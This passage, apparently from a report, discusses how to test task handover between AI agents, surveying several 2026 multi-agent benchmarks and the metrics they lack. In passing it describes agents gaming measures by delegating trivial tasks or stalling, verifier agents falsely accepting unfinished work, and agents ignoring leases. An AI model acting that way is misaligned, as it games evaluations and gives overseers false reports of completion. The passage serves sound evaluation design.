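To make sure a task requires delegation, the tester can set a deadline that one agent can't meet, or give the delegator only some of the necessary tools, as *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* does. But permissions strict enough to force delegation may also make late writes impossible, so a deadline is better for most of the suite.

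A second figure can reveal avoidance in other kinds of work, as the measure of code sharing did in Anthropic's game experiment.

A delegator could also achieve clean handovers by delegating trivial tasks. Zhang recommends measuring how much of the subagents' work is relevant to the task and how much time it saves. A delegator could also avoid mistakes by waiting. Paliskara and colleagues saw agents stall as teams grew, so the test suite needs a time limit after which an unfinished task counts as a failure.

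Another agent's approval is weak evidence that a task is finished. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams with system-enforced roles, found that verifying agents often failed at their job, and it lists false acceptance as a priority for future work. The shop's own tests should determine whether the migration is complete.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 leave out

| Source | What it measures | What it could add to a handover test |
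|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | Whether two agents' changes merge and pass the tests for both features | A comparison with one agent on the same work |
| *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* | Whether actions and database changes match the expected ones | Evidence of tasks that nobody carried out |
| Xia and colleagues | Tests that fail only when two changes meet | A count of failures that a lack of skill can't explain |
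| *TeamBench* | Team performance under enforced roles | Evidence of false acceptance |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Group results when each user has a separate agent | Evidence of stalling |
| Sarkar | Duplicate work, conflicting edits and refused leases | The duplicate-work rate |

None of these measures late writes after a change of owner, orphaned running time, how long a task goes without an owner, or reclaims without notice. Sarkar measures the duplicate-work rate, but so far only with scripted agents. The same software can analyse logs from language models, and Sarkar plans to use it to study agents that ignore leases.

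The gap exists partly because ownership rarely changes during these tests. In the benchmarks from Khatua and Xia, each agent starts with its own task and normally keeps it to the end. *TeamBench* doesn't test roles that change during the work. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* includes real delegation, but its permissions prevent many of the writes that a handover test would need to count.

CooperBench would be a practical place to start because it already has tests for every feature and results for a single agent. Halfway through a task, one agent could hand its feature to a third agent and start on a different feature. The agents would have to share a repository, because CooperBench runs each agent in a separate container, where a late write by the feature's former owner could do no harm until the merge.
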